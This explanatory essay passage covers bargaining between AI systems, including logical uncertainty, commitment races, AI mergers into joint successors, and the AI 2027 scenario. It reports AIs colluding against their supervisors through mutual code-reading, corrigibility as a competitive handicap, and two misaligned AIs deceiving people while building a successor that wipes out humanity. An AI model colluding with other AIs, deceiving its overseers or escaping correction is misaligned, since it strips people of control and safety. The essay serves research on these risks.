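The timing of the bargain matters even if the agents agree about the odds. *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (Dai, 2012) considers two people who are building an AI together and don't know how powerful it will be or how efficiently it will serve each of their goals. They could fix the weights on their utility functions now, though those weights will probably look wrong once they know more. Or they could give the AI both utility functions and have it set the weights later with a bargaining formula.

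Suppose the successor will have one unit of resources to divide, and each agent gets zero utils if they fail to agree. There are two equally likely cases. In one, the whole unit is worth 10 utils if spent on Alice's goals and 1 util if spent on Bob's. In the other, the numbers are reversed.

| What they find out | Equal weights fixed in advance | Nash's rule applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Resources do more for Alice | 10, 0 | 5, 0.5 |
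| Resources do more for Bob | 0, 10 | 0.5, 5 |
| Expected in advance | 5, 5 | 2.75, 2.75 |

Fixed weights are better for both in advance, because the resources always go where they do the most good. But this depends on the two cases balancing out. If a unit turned out to be worth 10 to Alice and 9 to Bob in every case, fixed equal weights would give Bob nothing, while Nash's rule would split the unit, giving them 5 and 4.5. Alice and Bob could avoid both problems by using Nash's rule now to choose a plan for every case, if they could list all the cases.

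Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, explains why no rule is ideal here. He proves that if a Pareto optimal rule gives the same expected result whether people choose before or after they resolve their uncertainty, it must be utilitarian, meaning it maximises a weighted sum of utilities. A second theorem assumes only that nobody expects to lose by choosing early. Together with Pareto optimality and Nash's condition about removing options, this leaves only utilitarian and egalitarian rules. Nash's rule is neither, so in some cases one agent would rather wait while the other would rather sign now. Calculating these expected results also requires agreed probabilities, which agents with different priors may not have.

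Sometimes the missing fact is mathematical, and either agent could work it out by thinking. Dai's post gives an example with another pair of paperclip and staple AIs. A reliable source tells the paperclip AI that the millionth digit of pi is odd. Because the digit is odd, the paperclip AI controls a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. If the digit had been even, the staple AI would have controlled a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples.

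The staple AI now asks for control, arguing that before either AI knew the digit, both would have agreed to swap universes, since an even chance of 10²⁰ paperclips is much better than an even chance of 10¹⁰. If the paperclip AI should honour this imaginary deal, Dai asks whether it would also have to honour a deal it would have made before it knew that 1 + 1 = 2. If it shouldn't honour the deal, Dai asks whether it was also wrong to agree to such a swap before it knew the digit.

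A follow-up post, *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, considers an AI that must choose its decision procedure before it can compute the digit. It suggests that the AI would probably want a procedure that pays up later, even when shown a proof that it has lost. In the comments on Dai's post, one participant argued that the paperclip AI should keep everything, because both sides can compute the digit and the staple AI has nothing to offer. Another asked what the AI should do if it could rewrite itself before computing the digit, and the first admitted to being confused about the whole problem.

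A merger avoids the puzzle if Alice and Bob sign before either has calculated the digit, because the successor can then carry out the agreement. But if Alice has secretly computed the digit, she can propose a bet she knows she will win. Agents that think at different speeds therefore have the same problem as agents that have seen different evidence. The problem may be harder to detect in their case, because a calculation may leave no trace outside the agent that did it.

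### Racing to commit

An agent that wants to sign early may also want to commit early to an extreme demand. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, is concerned with agents that choose their actions entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether somebody's past bullying limited their options. In the earlier example, where Alice's fallback is 25 and Bob's is 10, if Alice makes it impossible for herself to accept less than 29, a Bob of this kind will give in, because 18 is better than 10. He could have done the same to her by first committing to accept no less than 27. If each commits before learning what the other has done, no deal satisfies both and they end up in the scramble.

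This can happen even if neither agent tries to bully the other. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to resisting unfair demands, but one measures fairness by Nash's rule and the other by Kalai and Smorodinsky's. In the cake example, Alice might insist on the 28.1 that Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule gives her, while Bob insists on the 23 that Nash's rule gives him. If Alice gets 28.1, Bob can have at most 22.1. They would fight over less than one util, and Alice would lose about 3 utils and Bob about 12 in the scramble.

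Bob could protect himself by sometimes refusing demands he considers unfair. Suppose he considers the Nash deal fair, and Alice demands 29. He could accept with a probability just below 72 per cent. Her demand would raise her gain from 2.9 to 4 if he accepted, but her expected gain would be slightly below 2.9, so she would have no reason to make it. If she demanded only her 28.1, he would accept about 94 per cent of the time, so a small disagreement about fairness would carry a small risk of conflict. This works only if Alice learns about Bob's policy before she commits to a demand.

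*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* is more optimistic about artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. It agrees that two sides could destroy each other by committing to threats at the same time, but it mainly disputes the claim that time pressure forces agents to commit so fast. If Alice and Bob could both safely wait, they could look for a better arrangement first. Whether they can depends on what each believes about the other, since waiting puts an agent at a disadvantage if its rival is about to commit.

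The agents could also agree in advance on a less wasteful outcome for cases where their demands clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, calls this kind of arrangement a *safe Pareto improvement*. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* describes one that leaves no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the other's demands. Alice would get 27.9 if she gave in to Bob's demand, and Bob would get 22.1 if he gave in to hers. When their demands clashed, they would take these payoffs instead of the scramble. This is still slightly wasteful, since Bob could get 23 without Alice getting less, but both do far better than in the scramble.

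The agenda acknowledges that the result depends on assumptions that researchers need to relax or understand better. For example, it may be harder to give agents a reason to accept such an arrangement if one of them has already committed. An agent that waited too long might then lose the option.

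## Could AI systems carry out such a merger?

No two AI systems are known to have negotiated a joint successor, built it and handed their resources over to it, but Wei Dai expects that future systems will be able to. In his 2019 post *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, he argues that AIs will probably coordinate far more easily than humans and on a larger scale, for example by combining their utility functions and becoming one agent.

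The first is about law. The economist Robin Hanson compared our future among far more capable robots to retirement in a foreign country. We would have few skills to offer, but we could live well as long as the robots respected our property, especially if they used the same laws to keep the peace among themselves. Dai replies that AIs that can merge don't need laws for that. If he is right, working to preserve our legal institutions for this purpose is probably futile.

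The second is about *corrigible* AIs, which let people shut down or change them and any successor they build. Dai thinks such an AI could not merge with one that isn't corrigible, or that answers to different people. Suppose Alice is corrigible and Bob isn't. If Alice's operators keep control of the successor, they can use it against Bob after he has given up his resources. If they lose control, Alice has helped build a successor they can't correct. An AI that is safe in this sense might therefore be less competitive than one that isn't.

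Still, Bob might take the risk. In the cake example, a successor with equal starting weights is worth 27 to him and a scramble is worth 12. If he sees a 30 per cent chance that Alice's operators will redirect the successor and leave him with nothing, he still expects 0.7 × 27 = 18.9 from merging. He would refuse only if he put the chance above about 56 per cent. But he could demand more weight to make up for the risk, so Alice might be worse off for being corrigible even if the merger went ahead.

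Critics of Dai's argument reply that the ability to coordinate comes in degrees and will probably grow gradually. People would then see AIs becoming more unified and could pull back before the harm became extreme. On this view, we will hand over control when AIs coordinate only modestly better than humans, and smarter minds can deal with perfect coordination later. Law and trade also tend to develop among agents of unequal power because war is destructive, and they needn't collapse just because some agents cooperate unusually well.

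Dai accepts that progress may be gradual but doesn't think this will stop AIs from eventually acting as one. He also asks how anyone knows that the problem will still have a solution once people have given up control. Gradual progress helps only if people notice it and are willing to stop.

Merging may also be harder than Dai suggests. It could spare two AIs the work of enforcing an agreement, but they would still have to reach one, and bargaining over weights gives each reasons to lie and make threats.

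### Finding the goals in a neural network

Dai's proposal seems to require that each AI has a utility function to combine, but today's leading systems are neural networks, and nobody has written a utility function into them. Dai answers that the AIs wouldn't have to write one down. Each could isolate the part of its network that encodes its goals, and the successor could optimise a weighted average of the two parts' outputs. He concedes that the AIs would probably have to look inside these parts to choose the weights. He expects that AIs with separable goals could merge and would therefore outcompete any whose goals were too entangled with the rest of their networks.

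Language models have preferences that a utility function can describe, at least roughly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They made each model choose between two outcomes at a time, repeated each question with the order reversed, and then looked for scores that would predict the model's choices.

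The scores fitted larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples formed a cycle, where a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average value of its prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the highest-scoring option more than 60 per cent of the time, but they still often named something else.

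Two other results bear on Dai's answer. Simple linear formulas could predict the scores from a model's internal activity, and in larger models they did so nearly as well as scores fitted directly to the model's choices. Mazeika and colleagues also retrained a model to share the preferences of a citizens' assembly, and the change carried over to new situations. In principle, one could retrain a model towards a weighted sum of two models' scores in the same way. However, reading a score from a network is much easier than removing whatever produces it. The preferences were also answers to hypothetical questions, with nothing at stake.

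The same study found that larger models have more similar utilities, possibly because they learn from overlapping data. If this trend continued until two AIs wanted exactly the same things, they could average their priors without violating any preference they share. But two AIs with similar values could still compete if each wants its own operators to benefit.

Engineers already "merge" neural networks in another sense, by averaging the parameters of two models, usually versions of the same base model, to combine some of their skills. The models don't negotiate or hand over any resources, and nothing guarantees that the merged model will pursue a weighted sum of their goals. Its predictions may not be an average of theirs either, because a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its parameters. Even if its predictions were an average, the merged model would only have a compromise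 prior, which both AIs in the safe example would refuse.

### Building the successor together

Each AI also has to make sure that the other hasn't tampered with the successor. Tim Freeman, who discussed these questions on the same mailing list as Dai, proposed that Alice and Bob agree on a design and build the successor together in a place that both can monitor. Once both were satisfied, they would transfer their resources to it and shut down.

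Checking a newly built successor may be easier than checking an AI that already exists. If Alice shows Bob some source code and claims it is hers, he has to find out whether that code really controls her hardware and whether anything hidden could override it. If they build a new system, he can watch every part go in. They can also choose a design that is easy to inspect, which Alice's own may not be.

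The transfer is risky too, because Alice might keep her resources after Bob has given up his. They can guard against this by programming the successor to act exactly as Bob would if Alice fails to transfer, and as Alice would if Bob fails. The successor carries out the compromise only after both have transferred their resources, so neither loses by going first. Alice could still keep resources that nobody else knows about.

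Joint construction suits conventional software better than neural networks, because two AIs that watch a training run can know exactly what data and methods went into it without knowing what goals the trained network has.

How sure Alice and Bob need to be that the successor will work as agreed depends on their fallbacks. These examples assume that a faulty successor would be worth nothing to either of them. If each has a fallback of 12 and the deal is worth 27 to each, they need to be only about 44 per cent sure. If Alice's fallback is 25 and the deal is worth 27.9 to her, she needs to be about 90 per cent sure.

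### Reading each other's code

Programs that can read each other may be able to cooperate without building anything new. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that play a prisoner's dilemma after inspecting their opponent. One of these, DupocBot, cooperates if it finds a proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Critch and two colleagues had already proved that two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate.

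In practice, a program may learn only a little about its opponent, so Duclaux and colleagues varied how much the programs could learn about each other. They found that more transparency led to more cooperation, which they regard as a danger because many safety methods rely on AIs to check one another. A tool that lets Alice and Bob verify each other's intentions could also help them collude against the people supervising them.

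Their players are small formal programs, and reading an opponent's code has been much less useful in open competition. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), the programs that did best in a 2013 tournament of this kind ignored their opponents' code because analysing it was so unreliable.

Language models can often predict how a simple strategy will behave by reading its code. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 per cent of the time when they scrambled every name in the code. Strategies that used randomness were harder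 to predict.

Newer models would probably do better, but checking a successor is much harder. These strategies were short programs facing one known opponent, and nobody had written them to fool the reader. A successor might be an enormous neural network that has to behave well in situations nobody foresaw, and the other side may have hidden a flaw in it.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other over ten rounds. After each round, the copies could see their opponent's last program and rewrite their own. Some copies were told to use deception where it helped, but they did not do much better than their opponents. The programs relied on reading the opponent's code most in the first round. After that, the copies mostly adapted their programs to what they had seen. Alice and Bob could not learn about each other this way, because they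 can merge completely only once.

### Keeping two priors intact

In his 2019 post, Dai discusses combining utility functions but not what happens if the AIs hold different beliefs. Merging into a successor that keeps both priors also requires each AI to be able to read the other's prior. Otherwise, it can't tell whether the other has invented one to get a better deal. The successor then has to preserve both priors. A single network that kept learning from what it observed could easily end up with one set of predictions in which neither original prior was recognisable.

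One solution would be to store a fixed copy of each AI inside the successor and have both copies score every plan. The successor could then choose the plan with the highest total score, without separating beliefs from values. The larger models that Mazeika and colleagues tested already give scores of roughly this kind. They valued an uncertain event, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election, at close to the average value of its possible outcomes, so their beliefs about those outcomes were part of the score.

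Scoring plans is enough only if the successor plans for everything in advance. If it decides as it goes along, it has to shift the priority weights after each observation to stick to the plan that was best at the start. So each copy has to give a reliable probability for whatever the successor observes.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether seven recent language models give probabilities that are consistent with each other. For example, Potash showed a model a news source's track record and its report on some claim, and asked how likely the claim was to be true. In separate conversations, he asked how likely the source was to be careful, how likely the claim was if the source was careful, and how likely it was if the source was careless. The last three answers imply an answer to the first question, so he could compare that with the answer the model gave. Each model answered 1,590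 questions.

| Model | Average gap, in log-odds |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 |

Near 50 per cent, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. For the two best models, the average gap was less than 2 points. Some of the inconsistency came from the wording of the questions, and averaging several answers would reduce it. But Haiku, Gemini and DeepSeek also had substantial gaps that persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

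Gaps like these could add up in a successor with shifting weights. With a gap of 0.37, Alice's copy might assign an observation a probability of 50 per cent when asked directly, while its other answers implied 59 per cent. The successor would multiply her priority weight by 0.5 or 0.59 depending on how it asked. If the gap were in the same direction for ten observations in a row, the two ways of asking would give her weights that differed more than fivefold. Potash found that the gaps mostly varied from item to item and did not consistently favour one direction, so many would cancel out.

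The other side can also exploit incoherent probabilities. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models about the next day's return on various stocks, with each question in a separate session, and calculated the guaranteed profit from betting against the answers. In one especially incoherent case, a model gave a 40 per cent chance that a return would fall in one range and a 38.33 per cent chance that it would fall in the next range, but an 81.67 per cent chance that it would fall in one or the other. A bettor could buy a bet paying $1 on each range, sell a bet paying $1 on the combined range, and gain about 3.3 cents whatever happened.

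The guaranteed profit averaged about 0.2 cents per dollar staked against GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and about 20 cents against Mistral Small 3.2. If Alice's beliefs were as incoherent as Mistral's, Bob could propose a successor that settled a series of bets between them. Alice would approve of each bet based on her own probabilities, but Bob would be certain to profit overall.

Irrelevant details in the prompt could make a model's answers about ten times more incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar also note that a model's answers may not reflect what it believes in any meaningful sense. This problem is more basic than inaccuracy, because if Alice's probabilities depend on how somebody phrases the question, the two AIs would first have to agree on which of her answers count as her prior.

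Both studies also gave the models evidence to reason from, but priors matter most when there is little or no evidence. A model could pass either test without having stable beliefs about anything its instructions leave open. Copies of one model presumably share whatever prior it has, so they could merge without reconciling different priors.

### The merger in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and colleagues in April 2025, illustrates how such a merger might work, but it isn't evidence that one will. In one of its two endings, an American system called Agent-5 and a Chinese one called DeepCent-2 have both developed goals that their makers didn't intend. In 2029 they propose ending an arms race by replacing themselves with Consensus-1, which they design together. Consensus-1 serves a compromise between the two AIs' own goals, though people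 believe it will serve both countries, and it wipes out humanity the next year.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues say that nobody could design such a successor today. They expect designing one to be easy once developers can reliably choose a superintelligence's goals, because a method that can make an AI follow a company's specification can also make it follow a treaty.

Replacing the old systems would still be tricky. One proposal is for both sides to do it gradually and under monitoring. If one side backs out when the replacement is 30 per cent complete, it has to fight the 30 per cent of its own infrastructure that already runs the successor, as well as all of its opponent's. Either side could hide some data centres, but the successor would soon run most of that side's infrastructure, and the treaty would bind it to search for them. This protection is weakest at the start, but neither side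 has given up much by then.

In a response to the scenario, Gatlen doubts that the merger would work. Agent-5 is much more capable than DeepCent-2, so DeepCent-2 might not be able to tell whether Agent-5 was deceiving it about the successor's design. Gatlen compares this to a market in which buyers can't tell good used cars from bad ones and so offer less for all of them. He also thinks a model's values are fused with its whole architecture, and roughly guesses that there is a 90 per cent chance Agent-5 would need more than a year to extract and transplant its values accurately. In that time, people might become suspicious or somebody might build a stronger AI.

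He suggests that the two AIs might prefer a lottery to a war, with the loser being deleted. In his example, a war has a 50 per cent chance of destroying both, a 40 per cent chance of Agent-5 winning and a 10 per cent chance of DeepCent-2 winning. A lottery that Agent-5 wins 80 per cent of the time and DeepCent-2 20 per cent doubles each one's chance of survival. Neither has to combine its goals or beliefs with the other's, but they still need a way to make sure the loser is deleted.

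As with the coin toss between paperclips and staples, each AI would accept a lottery for complete control only if its odds were better than its own estimate of its chances in a war. By accepting, the two AIs would also give up whatever they could gain by sharing or by betting on their disagreements.

In describing the deal, *AI 2027* covers the two AIs' interests and values but doesn't mention differing beliefs. Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 come from rival companies, so they might well have different priors. They could share their evidence before designing Consensus-1, but if they still disagreed, a treaty that listed only their goals would not determine how their successor should act.
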